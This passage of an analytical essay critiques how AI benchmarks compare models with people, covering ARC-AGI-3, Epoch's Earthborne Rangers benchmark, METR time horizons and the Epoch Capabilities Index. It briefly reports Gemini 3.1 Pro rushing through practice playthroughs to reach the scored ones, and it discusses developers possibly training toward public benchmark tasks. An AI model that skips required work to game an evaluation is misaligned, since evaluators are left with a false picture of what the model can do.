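Other teams gave models a memory in other ways. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) described a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens on screen, and uses it to plan moves. Using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, both older than GPT-6 Astra, the team reached 99% on the public games.

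This suggests that the older models could already work out the games if something prompted them to keep a precise record. But scores on the public games are weak evidence of how a system handles new ones. The foundation has released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. Zeng and colleagues also reran every game on which the first model scored below 80 and kept the better result, an advantage the human testers did not have.

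The foundation's competition is a stronger test, because entrants cannot see the games that decide it. Their programs must run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open-weight model and a single graphics card. The agent saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, and consults them when older parts of the conversation are no longer available.

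Both entries score well above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, though on different games. The foundation keeps such systems off its official leaderboard because their designers, unlike the people in San Francisco, knew what kind of game was coming and prepared for it.

### Why the foundation does not call this AGI

By the benchmark's own measure, GPT-6 Astra learned the games faster than people. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize still declines to call it AGI, noting that it said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. Its more substantial reason is that the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and definite goals, while real situations are complex and often have neither. Each player also gets only one attempt, so the score doesn't measure improvement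 with repeated practice.

ARC Prize had made bolder claims before any model did well. On its 2025 preview page, also called *ARC-AGI-3*, it promised the first evaluation of "human-like intelligence" in AI and stated that AGI will have arrived when a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". When it released the human data in 2026, it wrote that AGI did not yet exist and presented the dataset as proof.

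These statements are strictly compatible with the foundation's present position. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as people do, and 135 grid games cover very few of those skills. A system that fails at games ordinary people can learn in ten minutes is therefore not general, but one that succeeds may still fail at other skills people can learn.

However, this reasoning makes the benchmark useful mainly for ruling AGI out. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the official leaderboard the larger purpose of helping the public sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence. The scores have been a poor guide to that. They rose from below 1% in March to almost 100% in September, in under six months, but few people would conclude that AI got nearly all the way to general intelligence in that time. Part of the rise came from a change in how models store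 their reasoning.

Leading models had difficulty understanding how a game works at all, but once they do, they usually finish it in about as many actions as a person or fewer. The foundation acknowledges that it predicted otherwise. It expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because a machine might solve a game but would need far more exploration.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also calls the result impressive but not proof of AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) is most interested in the precise symbolic notes that Astra kept about objects and rules, and thinks the key question is how robust that ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, where there is often no clear way to check an answer.

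Chollet's definition counts efficient learning as intelligence only relative to what the learner already knew, which the score does not measure. A model that had trained on many similar games would need few actions in a new one, and ARC Prize already suspects that such training raised scores on its grid puzzles. It tried to prevent a repeat by making the private games unlike the public ones, but it did not discuss in its account of Astra's results whether OpenAI had trained the model on games of this kind. Without knowing that, nobody can tell how much of Astra's efficiency came from learning during the test and how much came from earlier training.

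## Earthborne Rangers: whether people and machines improve with practice

ARC-AGI-3 allows one attempt at each game, so it can't measure how much players improve with practice. EBR-bench, which Epoch AI launched in July 2026, has people and models play the same obscure board game up to ten times and counts only the last two playthroughs. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) argues that such improvement matters outside games because a system that learns on the job could become good at work it first does badly. It could also acquire dangerous abilities after its release, when the safety tests are over.

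### The game and its score

In Earthborne Rangers, the player explores a wilderness, gets past obstacles and pursues missions. The benchmark covers the first five in-game days of a campaign that normally lasts 20 to 25, and these take an experienced person two to four hours. The 21 objectives include completed missions, unlocked rewards and notable events, and players have to discover the objectives themselves. Epoch chose the game because models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it consists almost entirely of cards, so weak visual perception should not hold a model back.

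Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards. Where another game would take away health points, this one deals out "fatigue", which moves cards from the deck to a separate pile. The day ends when the deck is empty, so the deck is the player's health, remaining time and stock of resources all at once. Epoch's figures fit a simple formula, in which every round uses up one card in addition to those lost to fatigue:

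rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round).

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

An expert therefore gets about twice as many rounds as those two models did, and more rounds mean more chances to complete objectives.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the current procedure. A model plays the game ten times, and its score is the better of its last two playthroughs, so completing 7 objectives in one and 11 in the other gives a score of 11. Epoch repeats the whole run five times per model. The model can consult the rulebook, look up cards and keep notes in files. Whenever the conversation reaches 250,000 tokens, which happens several times per playthrough, the harness compacts it by replacing the full record with a summary. A model can carry what it learned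 in its first playthrough to its tenth only through those summaries and its notes.

### Thirteen people from the makers' networks

Epoch's first human baseline was one experienced player who had recently completed 20 of the 21 objectives. Its estimate for newcomers, 0 to 8 objectives on a first playthrough, was only a rough guess. Between July 15 and August 15, 2026, Epoch ran a study with 15 people from the benchmark makers' personal and professional networks. Some already knew Earthborne Rangers. They played through a text interface built on the same game engine as the models' version, and Epoch strongly discouraged them from looking for help online. Epoch's results exclude two people who dropped out early.

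These 13 people don't clearly represent any population. They knew someone who builds AI benchmarks and were willing to spend up to 60 hours on a difficult card game, so the closest description is probably motivated adults interested in games or AI. Adults in general would presumably do worse, although nobody has tested that. The average also mixes newcomers with people who had played before, so unlike ARC-AGI-3's baseline, it isn't a newcomer's score.

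Thirteen people is a small sample even for that narrow group. If individual scores had a standard deviation of five objectives, the 95% confidence interval around the average would extend about three objectives either way. Leaving out the two who quit may also have raised the average, if they quit because they were doing badly.

Pay probably raised it as well. Participants earned $30 an hour, plus 25% if they reached 10 objectives and another 25% if they reached 15. Someone who used all 60 hours would have earned $1,800, or $2,700 with both bonuses if they applied to the whole amount. Epoch's participants therefore had much more incentive to keep going than the ARC-AGI-3 testers did, at least up to 15 objectives, after which a higher score earned nothing more. This seems a sensible way to measure what people can do when they try, and the models are also told to aim for a high score. It is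 less useful for measuring how well people would play without these incentives.

The participants did not all get the same amount of practice, because anyone could finish early by declaring that their next two playthroughs would be the scored ones. Having to declare this in advance stopped people from picking their best results afterwards. But someone who stopped after five playthroughs had practised only three times, while a model always practises eight times.

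### Two ways to compute a learning score

A high final score can come from practice or from being good at the game to begin with. Epoch therefore calculates a learning score, the final score minus a starting score. It gets the starting score differently for people and for machines.

For a person, the starting score is the better of the first two playthroughs. Suppose someone completes

2, 4, 5, 7, 6, 9, 10, 9, 11 and 12 objectives.

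The better of the last two is 12 and the better of the first two is 4, so the learning score is 8.

For a machine, the starting score comes from a separate run of two playthroughs, in which Epoch tells the model to score as high as it can immediately. Suppose a model scores 9 and 11 in the last two playthroughs of its ten-playthrough run, and 6 and 8 in the short run. Its learning score is 11 − 8 = 3.

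The two methods can give very different learning scores for exactly the same play. During the long run, the model knows that the early playthroughs don't count, so it may use them to experiment. If it scored 3 and 5 in its first two, the method used for people would give it a learning score of 11 − 5 = 6, twice the other method's score.

Epoch AI acknowledges that this may inflate the human learning scores, since people also knew that their early playthroughs didn't count. It expects the effect to be limited because the game is hard enough that beginners would score low anyway. Its staff also reviewed game records and saw nobody treating the early playthroughs as throwaways. That is some reassurance, but someone playing seriously can still try a risky deck to see what it does, because the result doesn't count.

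Epoch could not give the same person a separate short run, because someone who has already played is no longer new to the game. It could have given the short run to a different group and compared the averages, but with 13 participants the result would have been too imprecise to be much use.

The machines' learning scores are also imprecise, because each is the difference between two noisy averages. With five runs of each kind and a standard deviation of two objectives, a gain would have to reach nearly three objectives before it was unlikely to be due to chance.

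The learning score also has a ceiling. A model that completes 18 objectives without practice can gain at most three more, however well it learns, so a low learning score will become harder to interpret as models start from higher scores.

### From flat scores to gains of several objectives

At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement even over 30 playthroughs, and all scored far below the expert's 20. Newer models outscored those of a year earlier, but Epoch AI found that this was only because they started higher.

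The models used their practice poorly. A player chooses among four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which gives 32 basic types of deck, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Yet every model used one type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and at least one model never tried another. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach the scored ones.

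Epoch also gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. With it, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions helped more. So the models could make some use of good advice, but they weren't writing such advice in their own notes.

Since GPT-6 Astra's release in September, Epoch AI reports, frontier models have averaged above the median person in its study and have occasionally matched the best. Part of this improvement is better play from the start. Models have improved quickly at card games in general. Epoch AI's researcher page *Benjamin Ou*, which summarizes recent reports, describes how models went within months from barely being able to beat the computer game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of the time at its easiest setting.

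The learning scores rose as well. In July they were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained between two and three. Epoch attributes the rise to better notes.

In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5 is not among them, perhaps because its large gain came in only one setting. If the comparison with people uses Epoch's usual two definitions, the human figure is more likely than the models' figure to be too high, and the remaining gap may be smaller than it looks or may not exist.

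### The banned card

GPT-6 Astra at first completed all 21 objectives in more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI. It did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it avoid much of the game's difficulty, such as managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Stewart (2026), in Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, called this "a creative way to break our board game benchmark". Epoch removed the card from the game and the reference files on September 22, and Astra's published score, which is lower, comes from a run without it.

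Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game instead of whether a model can find "one weird trick", and because Astra had nearly saturated the test. But Epoch accepts that the strategy was legitimate, and the best person in its study had used the same card. Noticing that one card is far stronger than the rest is a large part of what practice at a card game teaches, so the ban removed one of the most valuable things to learn.

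It seems to have little effect on comparisons among models. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how powerful it was, and when Epoch tested several of them without it, their scores did not change significantly. Epoch reran GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 under the new rule and kept the old scores for the rest.

Comparisons with people are less reliable. Epoch's chart marks the average and best human scores, both from games in which the card was allowed. The best person might not have done as well without it, so a new model that scores lower could be just as good under equal rules. Epoch also plans to keep testing new models with the card allowed, which would give a fairer comparison, but it will report any notable results in separate articles rather than on the chart.

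The card was one of several changes in the benchmark's first three months. At launch, a model's score was the average of its final playthroughs, but since July 27 it has been the better of the last two. A model that finishes with 6 and 10 would get 8 under the first rule and 10 under the second. Some older models on the chart still have scores calculated under the first rule.

The point at which compaction happens also affects scores. When Epoch AI compared the 250,000-token limit with a much higher one, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better at the lower limit and Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse. These differences equal 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, about as much as most leading models gained from practice in October. For a while Epoch ran every model at both limits and kept the better result, which tends to favour the models tested during that period. It now uses the lower limit for every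 model except the Fable series.

### What the auditors wanted changed

Epoch hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to review the original version in July. According to Epoch, the auditors called EBR-bench "extremely well constructed" as a game benchmark, but were less satisfied with it as a test of learning and thought the setup kept models from showing what they could do. They also found a bug in the game engine, which Epoch fixed on August 27. The human study had finished by then, so people and early models presumably both played with the bug.

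The auditors recommended runs without notes or compaction, to show how much each contributes. Epoch AI replied that a model could hardly get through the game without them, and pointed to its two-playthrough runs as an approximation. Those runs show whether practice helps, but not whether the benefit comes from notes or compaction, because the model still uses both.

The auditors also saw that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with anecdotes instead of strategy. They suggested making models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, and timing compactions to fall at natural breaks in the game. Epoch declined because keeping good notes and coping with compaction are part of what it wants to measure. It found a proposal to use one compaction method for all models more persuasive, but kept each developer's own method because customers would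 use that.

These replies are consistent if the purpose is to find out how well a product learns as sold, but less convincing if it is to compare a model's ability to learn with a person's. A model's memory of the game could be replaced with a summary partway through an in-game day, while the human participants kept their own memories throughout. The ARC Prize Foundation met the same problem with ARC-AGI-3 and now reports scores for two harnesses. Epoch accepts that its benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn.

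The auditors' request for many more playthroughs may be worth reconsidering. Epoch tried runs of 18 playthroughs and dropped them in September because they cost a lot and had little effect. But most of the evidence that they had little effect came from models that were barely learning. The models that now improve over ten playthroughs might well continue to improve over 18, and a person can need dozens to master the game.

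### Exploring first, answering later

Astra's card also points to a limitation of any test that scores players on the same game they practised. A player can score well with one winning trick while understanding little else. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutumnBench, which guards against this by separating exploration from the test.

AutumnBench has 43 small grid worlds, each with its own hidden rules. The examinee first explores a world with no goal and no points, then takes a scored test in a different but related version of it. Each world has three kinds of test, for a total of 129 tasks. The examinee has to fill in a hidden part of a sequence of events, plan how to bring about a given result, or work out how the world's rules have changed. Because examinees don't know during exploration what they will have to do later, they need to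 learn how the world works in general.

Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with three leading models of the time, and the people did better. Giving the models more computation helped in some worlds but not in others. The human sample is about 40 times the size of Epoch's, so its averages should be much less sensitive to a few unusual players. But the machine results predate the large gains on the fairly similar games of ARC-AGI-3, and current models might do far better.

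AutumnBench scores examinees only after they have explored, so someone who guesses well how such worlds usually work can do well without having learned much. Epoch's two-playthrough runs check for this. AutumnBench's worlds are also small, while an examinee in Earthborne Rangers has to retain lessons over 20 hours or more of play.

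## METR's time horizons: tasks measured in skilled working hours

The part of Earthborne Rangers that Epoch AI uses takes an experienced person two to four hours. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested using durations like this to describe how general a system is, instead of asking only whether it is an AGI. He calls a system a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do them. For example, a one-second AGI would have to beat the experts at recognising objects in a picture, a one-hour AGI at sitting exams or writing short articles, and a one-month AGI at building large software applications.

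A full test would need timed experts from most kinds of mental work. METR's time horizons measure something much narrower, mostly using software tasks. Human completion time is only a measure of each task's difficulty. The machine passes if its answer is correct, and doesn't have to outperform a human.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. People with relevant skills first make timed attempts at each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

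The model then attempts every task about six to eight times, and an automatic scorer passes or fails each attempt. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success, p, from the logarithm of the task's length, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. h is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and this is the model's time horizon.

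Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 1. The odds of success are then h/t, so they halve whenever the task doubles in length:

| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Real curves tend to be a little flatter, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as the 50% ones.

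A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks at its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take skilled people, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A long task also has to be a single connected piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

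Failures on very short tasks can lengthen a model's measured horizon. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR refitted the curve counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. A few failures on trivial tasks had made the original curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. The refit almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. For the most capable models, the headline 50% figure therefore depends partly on tasks that people finish in minutes.

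### Skilled people who are new to the project

METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR hired them as contractors, largely through its staff's professional networks, and paid them extra for speed or success. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the models.

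Someone who works on a program every day knows where things are and why earlier colleagues built them that way. The contractors started each task without this knowledge, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and thinks its times probably overestimate how long an insider would need. The reference population is therefore skilled professionals without that background, which is very different from a representative sample of adults.

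A different reference population gives different horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a set of machine-learning tasks, but uses a language model's estimates of how long a median AI researcher would take without AI help. METR timed real people and let them use language models on some of the tasks. In early 2026 the WeirdML horizons were almost four times as long as METR's, but they doubled at a similar rate, about every five months. The tasks differ too, so the choice of people can't explain the whole gap.

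### Why only successful attempts count

METR leaves failed attempts out of the average because the time someone spends before giving up is a poor measure of how long the task takes. But this biases the average towards fast people. Suppose four testers have eight hours for a task. One finishes in two hours, one finishes in eight, and two run out of time. The recorded length is four hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times, although the median tester would have needed more than eight. ARC-AGI-3's baseline has the same weakness, since it also excludes players who never finish a level.

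Applying the same method to the human testers gives them a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, because they often failed tasks. Taken at face value, this figure means that skilled professionals fail half the tasks that take such professionals an hour and a half, and that leading models overtook them during 2025.

METR replies that the figure is artificially low because testers often stopped for reasons other than inability. They were paid extra for speed and success, so it could make sense to drop a task that was going badly and move on to another. This defence is reasonable, but the testers' real horizon remains unknown. A model with a two-hour horizon may not have overtaken them, and one with a 27-hour horizon may not be as good as a person who works for 27 hours.

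*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* proposes measuring horizons relative to people, which in effect means finding the task length at which the model and the human testers have the same success rate. This sounds fairer, but the answer is extremely sensitive to the slopes of the two curves. For the model with a 4-hour horizon and a β of 1, and people with a 1.5-hour horizon and a β of 0.5, the curves cross at about 11 hours. If the people's β were 0.9, the curves would be almost parallel and would cross at about 27,000 hours. The title's 444 billion minutes, which is more than 800,000 years, presumably comes from two curves that were even closer to parallel.

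### Tasks that nobody finished

When no tester completed a task, or nobody tried it, a researcher estimates how long it would take, sometimes after consulting an expert. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR adopted in January 2026 have estimated times. The share is much higher among long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times.

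METR checked its estimates on tasks that also had measured times. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 12 hours could easily take from three to 48 hours. A single timed attempt was not much better, at a factor of about three.

Errors in the recorded task times make the best models' horizons too long, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times are too high. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%.

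Because there are so few long tasks, each one also has a lot of influence. When METR excluded the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, the suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have trained for them even without meaning to.

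### The November 2026 update

By May 2026 the suite was too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the suite with harder tasks, many far longer than the old ones. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

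Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for models released between 2019 and early 2025, or just over threefold growth per year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

The update also includes tasks that require judgement, on which the models are weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models had to score philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. The second result is the clearer comparison with people, because many good engineers might also fail to design tests that METR's specialists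 find useful.

A likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on the tasks that are hard to score.

### How far the trend depends on the human times

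METR's chart has been unusually influential for a benchmark result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites a Google DeepMind engineer who described the chart as many people's first introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal. That influence makes it important to know how much of the trend would hold if the human times were wrong.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If the recorded times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, and a horizon of 27 hours would become about 12 or about 62.

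Such an error does not change the doubling time, because it multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor. If horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours become 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, each is still double the previous one.

ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's correction for overestimated long tasks would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, so if both corrections are right, they roughly cancel for those models.

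An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would also change the doubling time. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger testers, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to the rest, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

The choice of tasks and period has more effect on the doubling time than anything in that reanalysis. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, it recalculated the trend:

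| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the second row, progress is about 20% faster with the new suite. The estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, although neither model had changed. The 3.6 months in the November update is about 110 days, between the last two figures in the right-hand column, so it is not by itself evidence that growth has sped up since January.

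### The flat stretch from two minutes to half an hour

METR fits its curve by assuming that a task gets harder for a machine by the same amount with each doubling of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. They used the results of 26 models to estimate both how hard each task is for AI and how that difficulty depends on human time.

Over most of the range, a task's difficulty for models rose fairly steadily with the time a person needs to do it, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Raising it from 30 minutes to five hours requires a much larger improvement, although both increases are tenfold and have the same height on METR's chart.

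Nguyen and Fithian tested how well their curve and METR's straight line predicted results on tasks they had held back. Their curve had a better average on all 12 of their measures, and most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend in METR's chart.

They also calculated each model's ability without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these abilities nearly matched the horizons from the straight-line method. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on its software tasks, even where it is a poor guide to the length of task a model can handle.

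The suite they analysed had no tasks over 30 hours, and longer tasks may not follow the same line. Another flat stretch would make horizons jump with little change in ability, while a steep one would make steady progress look like a stall. This is a reason to be cautious about the new tasks in the November update, especially because researchers had to estimate how long the longest ones would take humans.

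### Software and everything else

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and can be done without knowing anything about a particular workplace. METR says AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. It gives both as reasons why an AI with an eight-hour horizon could not automate every job.

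METR (2026) found that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours for software but about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Ngo's definition of t-AGI would also count these weaker fields, so a model with a 27-hour software horizon could be a t-AGI only for a much smaller t.

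The method doesn't work for some sets of tasks. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer consists of freelance software jobs with known prices, which should roughly indicate how many hours each job takes. But OpenAI found that price did not predict whether a model would succeed. If longer jobs are no harder for a model, its success curve is flat and a time horizon has no clear meaning.

METR acknowledges that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly writes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two. The suite therefore probably contains few tasks that look hopeless for models, which makes rapid progress on it more likely.

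### Results from work inside OpenAI and Google

In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Google published data on how well AI does at real work inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with extrapolations of METR's trend and concludes that the extrapolations are far too high. The extrapolated 80% horizon for the leading model on September 1 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compares like with like, using the companies' own models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

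The 26.7 hours came from Naam's extrapolation, which converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, and not from METR's tasks, so these ratios are less damaging to METR than they appear. METR's own maximum in November was about the same number of hours, but at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is between a fifth and a tenth of that, as it was for earlier models, it would be roughly three to five hours, which is still some 13 to 27 times OpenAI's internal figure.

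Naam considers three objections: that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some real tasks are impossible. The last could matter a great deal, because METR tries to make its tasks solvable, while an employee can ask for something that nobody could do with the information available. If 15% of requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. In the earlier example with a 4-hour horizon, the 80% horizon would fall from an hour to 15 minutes. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon.

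Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Impossible requests would not explain this, because a constant share of them would shorten every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. Employees may have given newer models messier work as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement, and four months is a short period for estimating a trend. Even so, the slower growth is the more serious part of the criticism, because the growth rate had been the most robust result when ErnestScribbler varied the human times.

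Naam credits METR with understanding the gap between benchmarks and real work and trying to close it. METR had warned against reading an eight-hour horizon as eight hours of a professional's ordinary job. The internal data mainly weaken the claims of people who ignored that warning and extrapolated the chart to years of research work.

### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that we can only say AI progress is speeding up or slowing down if we measure it on an interval scale, where each additional unit represents the same amount of improvement. Celsius is an interval scale, but Lewis thinks no measure of AI capability is. A higher score usually means a better model, but the gap between two scores doesn't reliably show how much better. A small increase on a benchmark might reflect a large improvement in real capability, or the reverse.

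Suppose the time horizon rises from 1 hour to 2, 4 and then 8 hours in successive periods. Progress is accelerating if we measure it in hours, since the gains are 1, 2 and 4, but steady if we measure it in doublings, since each period adds one. METR's chart can show the same data either way, and the data don't make either version the correct one.

Whether to measure progress in hours or in doublings depends on what a reader wants to know. Someone interested in how much paid work a model could take over might care about hours, or about a threshold, such as whether it can finish a week-long project alone. Doublings are probably a better measure of how much the model has improved at solving problems, except in the range of task lengths where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder. They could detect this because they estimated difficulty separately from human time. Equal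 steps on METR's scale are therefore sometimes unequal in difficulty, but difficulty for machines is only one possible way to define progress.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, tracks models without using human times or any other human baseline. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks by estimating a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, so that

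expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is a number that describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The curve has the same shape as METR's. The difference is that METR gets a task's difficulty from people's times, while Epoch gets a benchmark's difficulty from the models' own scores.

This lets Epoch compare models that have never taken the same hard test. Suppose model A scores 30% on a benchmark and model B scores 80%. B also scores 20% on a harder benchmark that A never took. If *a* is 1 for both benchmarks, the formula places B about 2.2 units above A and predicts that A would score about 3% on the harder one. As old benchmarks saturate, newer ones can extend the scale upwards in the same way, as long as some models have taken both.

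The formula fixes only differences between models, so Epoch had to choose a zero and a unit. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. Nguyen and Fithian write that without a human unit, the index can draw on many more benchmarks, but its numbers are harder to interpret. An extra 10 points raises a model's expected odds on any given benchmark by a fixed factor, but Lewis doubts that it always amounts to the same gain in anything else.

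METR relied on the index to investigate whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main result as a doubling in the pace of progress since October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. That comparison makes sense only if a point gained in 2026 is worth the same as a point gained in 2024. The true acceleration is smaller if points at the top of the scale have become easier to earn, perhaps because developers now train more heavily on tasks like those in benchmarks.

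A high rank on the index also doesn't show whether a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. No one could have predicted this from the index, because no score on it corresponds to a competent employee's performance.

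## Percentile profiles: comparing machines with educated adults

A position on the Epoch index doesn't correspond to any person's performance. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a cognitive framework for scoring machines relative to people. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties and would report, for each one, the percentage of a human sample that the machine outperforms. The paper contains no human data, and the profiles it shows are hypothetical.

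### A percentile for each faculty

Burnell and colleagues drew the faculties from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The list describes what a system can do, however it does it, so a model can score well on attention or memory without having anything like a human brain.

The evaluation has three stages. First, the system attempts a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability, and the tasks should vary in difficulty and format and stay secret. An outside party should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people attempts the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the tester combines the system's and each person's results into one score per faculty and calculates what share of the people the system outscores. Averaging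 the results is simplest, but a statistical model that also estimates how hard each task is, as the Epoch index does for benchmarks, could be more informative.

Here are two invented profiles:

| Faculty | What it covers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in sights, sounds and text | 70 | 62 |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | 90 | 65 |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | 75 | 58 |
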